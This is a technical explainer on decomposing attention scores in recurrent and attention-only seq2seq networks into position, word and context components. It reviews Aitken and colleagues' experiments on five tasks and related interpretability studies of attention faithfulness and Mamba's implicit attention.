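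But an angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space of 128 dimensions, the size of the recurrent networks' hidden states, typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value. A small cosine can also give a large dot product if the vectors are long. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.05 have a dot product of 5, which is enough to dominate a softmax. The dot products are therefore a better guide than the angles.

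The **fall in a word's variance** is how much less the word's encoder states scatter around their average after the temporal components are subtracted. A large fall means that the word's state changes mainly with its position. In the example above, the states for A have a variance of 1 before the subtraction and 0 after it. Aitken and colleagues report a large fall for the movement commands and a much smaller one for translation.

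The remaining variance is the average squared length of the word's delta components, so this diagnostic and the first one measure the same remainder on different scales. Neither involves the decoder, so both give the same result for the positional and content networks. They measure how well position and input account for the encoder's states, but not which part of those states the decoder matches.

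One can rebuild the attention matrix from a few of the nine products by adding them up for each pair of positions and applying the softmax over input positions, then compare the result with the real matrix. Aitken and colleagues do this for one sorted sequence, showing the real matrix beside three rebuilt ones. The first uses the temporal product, the second uses the product of the decoder's input and encoder's delta components, and the third uses the product of the decoder's delta and encoder's input components.

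Total variation distance, which Jain and Wallace used for class probabilities, can also compare rows of attention weights, and it is more precise than comparing matrices by eye. Gibson (2025) used it in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* to test an approximation that splits the keys in the first layer of GPT-2 Small into position and content. Across six heads, the typical distance was 0.05, which means the approximation misplaced 5% of the attention weight.

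A researcher should also report how well a simple alternative does, such as a uniform row. There are 511 ways to select from the nine products, and the best of so many may fit one sentence by luck, so the researcher should choose the selection using some sentences and score it on others.

**Zero input.** A temporal component is an average over real sentences, so it might contain something besides the network's own record of position. To check this, Aitken and colleagues set every input vector to zero, so that the encoder's states could change only through recurrence or, in the attention-only network, through the position vectors. On the letters-to-numbers task and the movement commands, the resulting states were close to the temporal components.

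### A shared vector can inflate the temporal share

Aitken and colleagues don't discuss the problems in the rest of this section, which follow from their formulas. The most serious is that the shares can change when the attention weights don't. Adding the same vector $v$ to every encoder state changes each score in row $s$ by $h^D_s \cdot v$. This amount is the same for every input position, so the softmax gives the same weights. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that the weights depend only on differences between scores. The shares change because $v$ is added to every temporal component, while the input and delta components stay the same.

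For example, add (0, 5) to every encoder state in the content network. This is the first row for AB:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu^D \cdot \mu^E$ | 10 | 10 |
| $\mu^D \cdot \chi^E$ | 2 | −2 |
| Score | 12 | 8 |
| Weight | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Share of the temporal product | 83% | 83% |

The temporal product's share is now 83%, up from zero, although the weights are the same and still depend entirely on the letters.

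Experiments on trained transformers confirm that such a vector makes no difference to the weights. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) tests the key bias, a learned vector that the network adds to every key. Replacing the key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5 left accuracy unchanged to four decimal places in three classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa-large. Doing the same to the query biases lowered accuracy on film reviews from 96.4% to 70.1%. A vector added to every query does change the weights, because its dot product with the keys differs from one input position to another.

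In the simple networks here, the encoder's states also serve as values, so adding $v$ shifts the context vector too. But the attention weights sum to 1, so the shift is exactly $v$ at every output position, regardless of the alignment.

The researcher should therefore compare how much each product varies across the input positions, not how large it is. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) applies the same reasoning to a different expansion of the score and drops the terms that are constant along a row. Here, one can subtract from each product its average over the row. Write $\tilde a^{(I)}_{st}$ for the result and $\tilde a_{st}$ for the full score treated in the same way. A revised share for row $s$ is then

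$$R^{(I)}_s = \frac{\sum_t \tilde a^{(I)}_{st}\,\tilde a_{st}}{\sum_t \tilde a_{st}^{\,2}}$$

The nine revised shares add up to 1, and a product that works against the pattern has a negative share. In the table, the temporal product has a share of 0 and the input product has a share of 1, with or without the added vector. Song and Zhong partly avoid the problem by subtracting the average of all hidden states before they separate out the position component. This removes a vector shared by the whole test set, but a product can still have a large constant part within a single row.

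This assumes a softmax over input positions. If the softmax were over output positions, adding the same vector to every decoder state would cancel out, but adding one to every encoder state would not.

The published shares need some caution for this reason. They describe only the largest scores, and a product that is large at the highest-scoring cell may be just as large at the low-scoring ones. On the movement commands, the temporal product's share is more than 77%, and a shared vector could account for part of that. It can't account for the whole pattern, because the temporal components alone produced a roughly diagonal matrix. Rebuilding the matrix avoids this problem. In the example with the added vector, the matrix rebuilt from the temporal product has a uniform row, while the one rebuilt from the input product has the correct row.

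### When words favour certain positions

The order of averaging makes no difference if each word is equally common at every position. This is roughly true in the letters-to-numbers task, since the researchers drew each letter at random. It is not true of the movement commands, where "twice" never comes first, or of English sentences, which often begin with "the" and usually end with a full stop.

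Suppose the test set for the two small networks has three copies of AB for every BA. The first position then usually contains an A, so its average state becomes (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). Without splitting the decoder's state, the table shows how the score of 2 for an A in the first position divides at the first output, depending on whether the researcher averages by position or by word first.

| Network | Averaged first | Position part | Word part | Remainder |
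|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Position | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Positional | Word | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Content | Position | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Content | Word | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The average taken first absorbs the variation that position and word share. Aitken and colleagues average by position first, so their method can make a network that matches by content look partly positional. Subtracting row averages doesn't correct this, because the variation wrongly assigned to position differs from one position to the next.

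*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* addresses the same problem in a similar method for splitting recordings of brain cells by two factors. It calls a dataset balanced if every combination of factors has the same number of data points, and it proposes a way to re-balance datasets that aren't. The method also needs every combination to be present. In one experiment, rats had to tell two odours apart and made almost no mistakes when the odours were pure, so the researchers left the pure-odour trials out of the calculation. Similarly, "twice" never appears at the start of a command, so that combination of word and position is missing.

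Another option is to estimate both sets of components together by least squares, as Bertinetto, Engel and Jansen (*ANOVA simultaneous component analysis*, 2020) do for chemical data. In the unbalanced example, this recovers the original position and letter vectors exactly. But Bertinetto and colleagues warn that in unbalanced data the variation due to each factor has no unique value, so any percentages depend on a convention. A simple precaution is to run the split in both orders and check whether the conclusion changes.

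The decoder's first input is always the start marker, which appears nowhere else, so no estimation method can separate the marker's effect from that of the first position. If the averaging by position is done first, the combined effect is all assigned to position, and the start marker's input component is zero.

### What the remainder contains

A large delta component can come from context, meaning information from other words in the sentence, or from the way a word and its position combine. For example, an encoder's state might be a single number, the product of a position code and a letter code, each of which is 1 or −1. In a balanced test set, the state averages 0 at each position and for each letter. The entire state is therefore delta component, although the letter and its position determine it completely.

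In the attention-only network, the encoder's state depends only on the word and its position, so its delta component can't contain context, however large it is. In a recurrent network, the delta component may contain context (such as the verb before "twice"), the combined effect of word and position, or both. Bertinetto and colleagues give the interaction between two factors its own term and leave only the rest as residual. A researcher with enough data could do the same by averaging the delta components for each pair of word and position. Whatever remained after subtracting that average would have to come from the rest of the sentence.

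Small samples, by contrast, make the delta component look smaller than it is. If a word occurs only once in the test set, its input component is the average of one state, so its delta component is exactly zero. With two occurrences, the delta component has on average only half the variance it should. This matters for translation, where Aitken and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 words in each language, many of them presumably rare. The remedy is to compute the averages on some sentences and measure the delta components on others. Late positions have a related problem, because only long sentences reach them. The temporal component at position 15 is an average over sentences with at least 15 words, which may differ from short ones in other ways.

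The paper reports no error bars and includes no code. Anyone who repeats the analysis should train several networks from different starting values and check whether the same products dominate.

The method also depends on the network having attention. Aitken and colleagues found that it gave little insight into the recurrent network without attention, whose states have to carry information about many words at once. An average for one position plus an average for one word can't represent that.

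### Averages and causes

The nine products add up to the score, so deleting one changes the score by exactly that amount. This is arithmetic, and it doesn't show that the network keeps position and content apart or that its output depends on the product. The temporal component is an average, so it also includes anything that tends to change as a sentence goes on. In a translation network, the component at position 10 might reflect how close the sentence usually is to its end rather than the number 10 itself. The zero-input check makes this less likely when the states match closely, but an all-zero input is unlike the inputs the network was trained on.

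A decomposition is more convincing when someone tests it by changing the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) expands a transformer's attention scores into interactions between parts of its query and key matrices. One interaction appeared to favour nearby words. Removing its contribution to the score eliminated attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly. Removing the part of the query matrix involved in that interaction also greatly reduced this attention. The equivalent test for a temporal component would be to replace the one at position 3 with the one at position 4, leave the input and delta components unchanged, and check whether the bright cell moves.

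## What the decomposition finds on tasks of rising difficulty

Aitken and colleagues applied the decomposition to five tasks, from replacing letters with numbers to translating English into French. On the easiest task, position alone explains the attention matrix. On translation, the matrix looks just as sensible, but no single product explains the scores.

The networks were small. For the artificial tasks, the recurrent network with attention had hidden states with 128 entries, the attention-only network had 256, and training took at most 20 minutes. For translation, both networks had hidden states with 128 entries.

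| Task | Words right | What makes up the scores | Alignment mainly by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace letters, same order | 100% | Temporal product | Position |
| Replace letters, reversed | Not reported | Temporal product | Position |
| Sort letters | Not reported | Decoder delta with encoder input | Content |
| Movement commands | At least 98% | Temporal product (over 77%) | Position, adjusted by the words |
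| English to French | Not reported | No product dominates | Unclear |

The missing accuracies matter because knowing how a network forms its attention matrix is less useful if the network may be bad at the task.

### Replacing letters

For the first task, the researchers drew 15 to 20 letters at random from a set of three. As position increases, the encoder's temporal components follow a curved path, roughly a circle in the recurrent network, and the decoder's follow a matching path. The two paths line up best at equal positions, so the temporal product is largest on the diagonal.

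Suppose the input begins B, A, C, A. At the fourth output, the decoder's state is almost entirely the temporal component for step 4. This component matches the encoder's temporal component for position 4, so that position gets most of the attention weight. The encoder state there also contains the input component for A, which has a large dot product with the output layer's vector for "1", so the network outputs 1.

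The task allows almost no other result, because the letters are random and the network can only use position to determine which one to replace next. A split that credited the letters would have been wrong, so the task is a good check on the method, but the result isn't much of a discovery. The researchers tried three kinds of recurrent cell, and the one exception came with LSTM cells, where the recurrent network attended to the last input position for the first few outputs. It was still 100% accurate, so a recurrent network can solve even this task without a diagonal attention matrix.

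In the reversed version, B, A, C, A, D becomes 4, 1, 3, 1, 2. One of the two temporal paths runs the other way, so the decoder's first component matches the encoder's last, and the attention matrix follows the opposite diagonal.

This explanation is incomplete if the inputs vary in length. With 15 letters, the third output has to match position 13, and with 16 letters it has to match position 14. The temporal product would have to be larger for position 13 than for position 14 in the first case and smaller in the second, but neither product changes between the two cases. Aitken and colleagues describe the task as otherwise identical to the first, in which lengths did vary. If lengths also vary here, something besides the temporal product must contribute, or the network makes mistakes.

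### The dictionary in the output vectors

Attention only selects a position. The output layer then scores each possible word by the dot product of that word's vector with what it reads. In the attention-only network this is only the context vector, so the score of output word $y$ splits in the same way as the hidden states:

$$w_y \cdot c_s = \sum_t \alpha_{st}\left(w_y\cdot\mu^E_t + w_y\cdot\chi^E_{x_t} + w_y\cdot\Delta h^E_t\right)$$

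Here $w_y$ is the output layer's vector for $y$, and $x_t$ is the word at input position $t$. The middle products, one for each pair of output and input words, work as a dictionary. In the letters task, the vector for "1" lines up with the input component for A. On the movement commands, the vector for "RUN" has its largest product with "run", while "and" and "twice", which have no output word of their own, are not the best match for any output word. In translation, the vectors for "la", "le" and "les" all have their largest product with "the".

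This supports the claim that the vector at the attended position supplies the output word. But the dictionary doesn't determine whether "the" becomes "la", "le" or "les". In the attention-only network, the encoder's state at "the" is the same whatever noun follows, so the noun's gender and number must reach the output through attention weight on another position, as in the "l' homme" example.

The recurrent network with attention could bypass this dictionary, because it has a second vector for each output word, which it multiplies with the decoder's state. In the letters task, these second vectors are nearly the same for every word except the end marker, so they raise those words' scores by about the same amount. The context vector contributes several times as much as the decoder's state to the gap between the two highest-scoring words, as it does for the movement commands. The paper gives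 no such comparison for translation, where the French already written is a much better guide to the next word.

### Sorting letters

To sort a list, a network needs an attention matrix specific to that list, and the average of these matrices resembles none of them. This explains why Aitken and colleagues found that the temporal product contributed almost nothing, while the product of the decoder's delta component and the encoder's input component contributed the most.

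After the network writes a B, the next correct letter might be another B, a C or a D, and neither the step number nor the last letter written determines which. Only the decoder's delta component can hold the information needed to choose.

However, the evidence for this is weaker than for the other tasks. It consists of the matrices for one list, and the paper doesn't specify which of the two architectures produced them.

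Networks with several heads can divide up the sorting. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a one-layer, attention-only transformer to sort numbers. By the end of training, its heads were organised in two main ways. In vocabulary-splitting, different heads handle different ranges of numbers. In copy-suppression, heads make certain numbers less likely to be copied. In such a network, one head's matrix would show only part of the sorting, and a bright cell in a suppressing head could mark a number that the head makes less likely. Anyone using the nine-product split would have to apply it to each head separately and check which outputs each head favours.

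### Movement commands

The movement commands come from a modified version of SCAN, a dataset of simple instructions. The researchers kept six of its words (run, walk, jump, and, left, twice) and joined short phrases with full stops. The main text gives the input length as 15 to 20 words, but the appendix gives it as 10 to 15.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| run left | LTURN RUN |
| run twice | RUN RUN |
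| run and jump | RUN JUMP |

Adding the products of the decoder's temporal component with the encoder's input and delta components raises the average share in the largest scores from more than 77% to more than 87%. All three products use the decoder's temporal component, so the decoder's state contributes little to these scores beyond information about which step it has reached. Most of the adjustment to a particular command comes from the encoder, where some words raise or lower their own scores.

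In the attention-only network, "and" lowers its own score at every position, which makes sense because it never produces an output. "Twice" also lowers its own score. For "left", the effect depends on how far the word is from the current output position. In "run left", "left" comes second but its output, LTURN, comes first. Accordingly, the score for "left" is low when its position matches that of the current output and higher when it is further ahead.

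The temporal product also has to account for "and", because each "and" shifts every later word one place further from its output position. In "run and jump", for example, "jump" is third in the input but second in the output. The networks learned to put the peak of the temporal product later in the input than the current output position, and the peak closely followed the average displacement that the researchers calculated from the training data.

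The size of the shift can be estimated from the dataset's 90 distinct sub-phrases. That number is consistent with nine single actions (three verbs, each alone, with "left" or with "twice") and the 81 ways of joining two of them with "and". If the researchers drew all 90 equally often, inputs would be about 20% longer than outputs, so the tenth output would match the twelfth input position on average.

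An average shift is wrong for any command with an unusual number of "and"s. In the attention-only network, encoder states depend only on a word and its position, and decoder states depend only on the step and the last word written, so no attention score can depend on how many "and"s came earlier. The paper doesn't explain how the network still gets 98% of words right.

Removing the temporal component lowers the variance of a word's encoder states by 90% in the recurrent network and 95% in the attention-only network. Position therefore changes every word's state in much the same way.

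Position does well here partly because the researchers left out of the dataset sub-phrases that need attention far from the diagonal, such as "run around thrice", which produces 24 output words. They also left out combinations of rules, such as "jump left twice". The result is good evidence about nearly diagonal tasks, but it doesn't show that position would explain as much on the full SCAN dataset.

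### English to French

For translation, the researchers used ParaCrawl, a collection of more than 31 million English and French sentence pairs gathered from the web. They kept sentences of up to 15 tokens. Training took 30,000 steps of 64 sentences, so the networks saw at most 1.9 million pairs.

The attention matrices are close to diagonal, and they leave the diagonal where French reverses the order of two words or uses several words for one. The matrix rebuilt from the temporal product alone is much less diagonal, and its diagonal is clearest at the start of the sentence.

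This happens because small differences add up. The French sentences were about 20% longer than the English ones on average, so the sixth French word corresponds to roughly the fifth English word, and the twelfth to roughly the tenth. The peak of the temporal product therefore drifts towards earlier input positions. However, sentences vary around this average. When the French sentence is as long as its English original, its third and twelfth words correspond to roughly the third and twelfth English words, but when it is 40% longer, they correspond to roughly the second and ninth. Position is therefore a good guide to alignment at the start of a sentence but becomes a poor one later. The temporal product also falls off more slowly around its peak at later steps, which makes it easier for the other products to move the weight elsewhere.

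None of the nine products dominates the scores over the whole sentence, though the temporal product is still the largest at early steps in the recurrent network. Subtracting the temporal component lowers the variance of a word's states by only 8% in the recurrent network and 25% in the attention-only network.

In the attention-only network, none of what remains after the subtraction can be context, so it must come mainly from the way a word and its position combine. In the recurrent network, much of it may be context from earlier words. The percentages don't show how large the remainder is compared with the differences between words. If a word's state hardly varies with position, most of that small variance could be left over without affecting the scores much.

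The decomposition does not give a short account of where the scores in the translation matrix come from, though the matrix may still be correct and the output may still depend on it. In the letters task, one product was enough to predict the matrix for a new input. Predicting it for a French sentence would take most of the nine products, including those with delta components, which can be calculated only after running the network on that sentence.

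### How far one average matrix goes

Aitken and colleagues conclude that the better a single average attention matrix fits every input, the more position explains the scores. The five tasks are consistent with this. At the two extremes, the conclusion follows almost from logic alone, because a matrix that stays the same when the letters change can't depend on them, and sorting the letters requires a matrix that does.

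The claim is more interesting for the tasks in between, but there are only two, and they differ in much more than how well an average matrix fits. Translation has a vocabulary of 30,000 words instead of a handful, and its networks learn a vector for each word, whereas the others receive a fixed code. A cleaner test would vary only how often "and" appears in the movement commands. The researchers could then measure how far each input's matrix lies from the average and check whether the temporal share falls as that distance grows.

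Cui and colleagues' solvable model of attention has a control of this kind. The layer has to imitate a target attention matrix, and one number sets how much the target depends on position versus meaning. The more it depends on position, the more training data it takes before attending by meaning becomes the better solution. This agrees with the conclusion from the five tasks, though that series didn't vary the amount of data. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, training from random starting values could end in either solution or get stuck in a different one, which is another reason to train several networks per task.

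Unlike many current networks, those in the series had only one attention head, no self-attention, and encoders that read in one direction only. Replacing the simple dot product with learned queries, keys and values gave very similar results, but only for the letters task and the movement commands. There is also no evidence about sentences longer than 15 tokens. No later paper seems to have repeated the nine-product analysis or criticised it by name. The most similar method is Song and Zhong's decomposition for transformers.

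In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, however, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) directly tested how well an average matrix can replace the real ones. They used BERT and two similar families of transformer, with 144 or 384 heads per model. They replaced every head's matrix with its average over many inputs, kept the rest of the model fixed and trained a small classifier on top. Performance fell by an average of 8% across six tasks, and replacing only half of the matrices made little difference to performance.

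That 8% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a classifier can do fairly well even if the heads contribute nothing. The researchers measure a baseline for the smaller version of RoBERTa by setting all its attention matrices to zero. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows the share of the heads' benefit that remains with the average matrices.

| Task | Original | Average matrices | Zero matrices | Benefit kept |
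|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Find names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Judge sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judge grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognise paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

The scores are rounded, so the shares are rough, but the differences are large. Average matrices are almost enough for labelling words, which usually depends on the neighbouring words. They do worst on the two tasks that compare sentences, where the relevant words can be anywhere. How much a fixed pattern explains depends heavily on the task, as it did in the five tasks of Aitken and colleagues. A fixed pattern needn't mean alignment by position, though, because about 40% of the average matrices put most of their weight on the markers at the start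 and end of the text, which are typical attention sinks.

In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) trained translation transformers whose attention depended only on position. They first fixed the self-attention so that each position attended to its near neighbours, which hardly changed the BLEU scores. They then also fixed the decoder's attention to the encoder, centring it for each output position on the input position predicted by the average ratio of sentence lengths. The temporal product learned the same correction in the French experiment. In a third version, only the last decoder layer attended to the encoder, using a single head with learned weights.

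| Languages | Training pairs | Learned attention to the encoder | Position only | One learned head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 10.5 million | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| English–German | 4.5 million | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–Romanian | 0.6 million | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English–German | 0.2 million | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English–Japanese | 0.2 million | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

With attention based on position alone, the BLEU score for French fell by only 9%. As with networks retrained on uniform weights, this doesn't show that an ordinary network works the same way. The contrast between French and Japanese is also partly due to differences in the amount of training data and network size. For German, the loss was 17% in the larger experiment and 30% in the smaller one. The fairest comparison is between the two smallest training sets, where the loss was 30% for German and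 49% for Japanese, which puts its verbs at the end of the sentence.

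## How the check differs in recurrent and attention-only networks

In a recurrent network, a bright cell at position $t$ shows that the network used the state at $t$, but not that it used word $t$, because context mixing adds information from other words to that state. In an attention-only network, the state depends only on the word and its position, so the distinction hardly matters.

A simple test for mixing is to change an earlier word and see whether the state at position $t$ changes. In the attention-only network it stays the same, whatever the network has learned. In a recurrent network it usually changes, and the researcher can compare that change with the one caused by changing word $t$ itself.

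### Two ways to process "run twice"

When the input is "run twice", the second "RUN" in the output depends on the verb before "twice". Aitken and colleagues worked out in detail how each network produces this second "RUN".

After the researchers subtracted the temporal components, the recurrent encoder's states at "twice" fell into three clusters, one for each preceding verb, and each cluster was close to the states for the verb itself:

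$$\chi^E_{\text{twice}} + \Delta h^E_t \approx \chi^E_{\text{verb}} + \Delta h^E_{t-1}$$

The input component of "twice" is the same in all three clusters, so the delta component must hold the verb's identity. A decoder that attends to "twice" after "run" therefore receives nearly the same information as it would from "run", and the output layer gives "RUN" the highest score.

In the attention-only network, the state at "twice" contains no information about the verb. When input and output have the same length, the product of the temporal components is largest at the matching position and second largest at the position before it. But the rest of the state at "twice" has a negative product with the decoder's temporal component. This lowers the score at "twice", so the verb before it gets the most weight.

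Here is the second output word in both networks, with invented numbers.

| Network | Input word | Temporal product | Adjustment for the word | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | run | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.269 |
| Recurrent | twice | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.731 |
| Attention-only | run | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.881 |
| Attention-only | twice | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0.119 |

Both matrices are right, because each shows which state supplied the verb. A reference alignment that linked the second "RUN" only to "run" would count the recurrent network's link to "twice" as an error. If the reference allowed only "twice", the attention-only network's link to "run" would be the error.

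Changing the attention weights should also affect the two networks differently. Moving weight from "twice" to "run" in the recurrent network should do little, since both states contain the verb, but moving it from "run" to "twice" in the attention-only network would remove the verb. Aitken and colleagues didn't run this test, but the prediction follows from their account of the states. A shuffling test could therefore make attention look unimportant in the recurrent network and essential in the attention-only one, although both use it to find a state that contains the verb.

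The recurrent network tends to attend to the end of a sub-phrase, but this doesn't explain how it orders the output words. For example, "run left" has to come out as "LTURN RUN". If both output words had exactly the same attention weights, they would have the same context vector, and the decoder's state would have to determine which word came first. Otherwise, a small difference between their two rows of weights must be enough to set the order. The heat map doesn't show which of these happens.

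### Running the network on empty input

The two networks also get their information about position from different places, as the zero-input run mentioned earlier shows. In that run, the encoder's states follow

$$h^0_t = F(h^0_{t-1}, 0) \quad \text{(recurrent)} \qquad\qquad h^0_t = F(0, p_t) \quad \text{(attention-only)}$$

To compare these states with the temporal components, Aitken and colleagues divided the length of the difference by the length of the original vector and averaged the result over the sequence. A result of 0 would be a perfect match. Their formula has the full hidden state in place of the temporal component, but it is clear from their description that they meant the temporal component.

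| Task | Network | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace letters | Recurrent with attention | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Replace letters | Attention-only | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Movement commands | Recurrent with attention | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Movement commands | Attention-only | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The recurrent network has no position vectors, yet on empty input its state follows nearly the same path as the temporal components. Training has therefore produced an update that keeps track of the step by itself. In the attention-only network, the low figures show only that averaging over many words gives nearly the same state as having no word.

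The recurrent decoder has the largest mismatch on the letters task. One possible reason is that it starts from the encoder's last state, which depends on the input, whereas the attention-only decoder has no such connection.

These ratios can make the match look closer than it is. Suppose all the temporal components share a vector of length 10 and differ from it by vectors of length 1. A zero-input run whose state never moved from the shared vector would score about 0.1, even though it contained no information about position. Aitken and colleagues also plotted the two sets of states and found them close together at every step, which is better evidence. A more informative ratio would divide by how much the temporal components vary between positions.

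Where a network gets its position information affects which tests a researcher can run later. In an attention-only network, a researcher can swap the position vectors $p_3$ and $p_4$, leave the words alone, and see whether the bright cells move. A recurrent network has no separate position vector to swap, and removing one word changes every state after it.

Aitken and colleagues also emptied only the decoder's input, so the decoder received no information about what it had written. The attention-only network trained to replace letters still got 100% of words right. This tests the output as well as the states, and it confirms that the decoder needs only the step number for this task. The same change probably wouldn't work for translation, where the next word depends on the words already written.

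### Where the split says little

In a recurrent network without attention, the split still recovers position. On the letters task, this network's temporal components were also close to its zero-input states. But the encoder's last state has to record every letter and its position.

Aitken and colleagues found that the encoder's states form a tree, in which all sequences start from the same state and branch with each new letter. With three possible letters, there are 243 different histories after five steps and more than 14 million after 15. The input component for A is an average over all the histories that end in A, so most of the information the decoder needs is in the delta component.

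The decoder could have merged these branches again as it produced the output. Two sequences that differ only in their first letter need the same outputs from the second step on, so they could share decoder states. The researchers saw no such merging. A large delta component can therefore contain information that the network no longer needs.

Even with attention, a recurrent network's state can carry information from earlier inputs. In the recurrent network with LSTM cells, the first few outputs attended to the last input position, so the state there must have carried the early letters. Accordingly, the states clustered less tightly around their input components. The attention-only network with LSTM cells didn't show this, which suggests that the step-to-step connection is the cause. An LSTM cell's separate memory also complicates the analysis. The memory passes from the encoder to the decoder,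 but the attention scores and context vector don't use it, so it can carry information that doesn't appear in any of the nine products.

### When recurrent states become interchangeable

Similar hidden states would help to explain why shuffled weights so often left the output of Jain and Wallace's classifiers nearly unchanged.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar the states are. They averaged the states of a text, took the cosine between each state and that average, and averaged the cosines. The result, which they call conicity, is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. It was 0.43 to 0.77 for ordinary LSTM encoders and 0.02 to 0.30 for random vectors.

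They then trained a second set of networks with a penalty on conicity. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in percent. The last column is for a network that processes each word without context.

| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Accuracy, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
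| Yelp reviews | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 92.9 |
| Diabetes notes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| CNN questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.1 | 58.2 | 37.4 |
| bAbI 1, simple questions | 0.56 | 0.07 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 42.0 |

With the penalty, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more. Removing states in order of weight, as Serrano and Smith had done, also changed the classification after fewer removals. Another version of the network, which subtracts from each new state its component along the sum of the earlier states, gave similar results.

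Even when conicity is high, shuffling the weights can change the classification. For example, the states (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction but differ in their second entry. If the output layer uses only that entry, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) give 0.7 and the shuffled weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) give −0.7, which reverses the classification. The diabetes notes may be a real example. Their states are more alike than those for the Yelp reviews, yet the notes were the main exception in Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiment.

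Low conicity doesn't mean that each state represents only its own word either. On bAbI 1, the penalised network answered every question correctly, while the network without context scored 42%, so the penalised network's states must still combine information from several words.

The penalty made the heat maps more convincing. Ordinary networks put 28.6% of their weight on punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens, and the penalty reduced that weight to 3.1%. Annotators preferred the penalised network's heat map for 72.3% of the Yelp reviews they judged. These results show that the heat maps became more plausible, but not that they became more faithful. In the ordinary network, the state at a full stop may summarise the sentence, so heavy weight there could be as faithful as the recurrent network's weight on "twice".

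Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a more direct measure. In a two-class network whose output layer has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the score before it becomes a probability is

$$w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t \left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

because the attention weights sum to 1. The final score is thus a weighted average of the scores that the states would give one at a time. If every state on its own would give the same probability of a favourable review, no choice of weights can change the result. In an example sentence from SST, most of the states in an ordinary network gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, even at neutral words.

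Tutek and Šnajder penalised the squared distance between each state and the vector for its input word to keep the states closer to their words. They call this tying. The table gives F1 scores, the points lost when they permuted the weights, and the average probability from a single state when the prediction was correct.

| Dataset | Ordinary F1 | Loss if permuted | Single-state probability | Tied F1 | Loss if permuted | Single-state probability |
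|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 0.59 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 0.89 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 0.62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 0.81 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 0.58 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 13.4 | 0.63 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 0.53 |
| Anaemia notes | 92.4 | 22.4 | 0.57 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 0.53 |

Tying made the output depend far more on where the attention weight fell, and lowered the score by at most 1.2 points. The F1 scores probably exaggerate the change. On IMDb, permuting the tied network's attention weights gave an F1 of 43.8, below the roughly 50 that random guessing would give on an even mix of reviews. The network must have shifted many reviews towards one class, which doesn't mean it lost all information about them.

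Training the network to predict hidden words from the words around them also usually increased the dependence on the weights. It isn't an obvious way to stop information spreading, though, because the state at a hidden word has to contain something about its neighbours.

Adding recurrent layers had the opposite effect to tying. On the newsgroup posts, uniform weights lowered an ordinary network's score by 9.8 points with one layer, by 0.9 with two and not at all with three. Tutek and Šnajder treat these results as preliminary, but they are what one would expect if each layer further mixes information from different words.

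In one study, dot-product attention with the default starting values always ended up uniform. Shuffling equal weights changes nothing, so a researcher should check that the weights vary before concluding anything from a shuffling test that had no effect.

Both studies improve the match between weights and words by training a different network, so they can't make an existing network's matrix easier to interpret. Tutek and Šnajder also say their method is by no means foolproof.

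### Attention matrices in state-space models

Some recent language models are recurrent again. State-space models, the best known being Mamba, carry a state from token to token and have no attention. Their update is linear in the previous state, which makes it simpler than an LSTM's. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, used this linearity to expand the recurrence and write each output as a weighted sum of the inputs so far, with the weights forming an implicit attention matrix.

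*Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) applies the same expansion to Mamba-2, in models for long videos that combine state-space layers with attention. When a single number $a_k$ sets how much of the state survives step $k$, it gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \left[(c_t \cdot b_j)\; \Delta_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} a_k\right] x_j$$

The expression in brackets is the weight. The dot product of $c_t$ and $b_j$ works like that of a query and a key, $\Delta_j$ sets how strongly token $j$ enters the state, and the product of the $a_k$ is the fraction of that contribution that remains at step $t$. The model computes all of these from the tokens, so even the fading with distance depends on the tokens in between.

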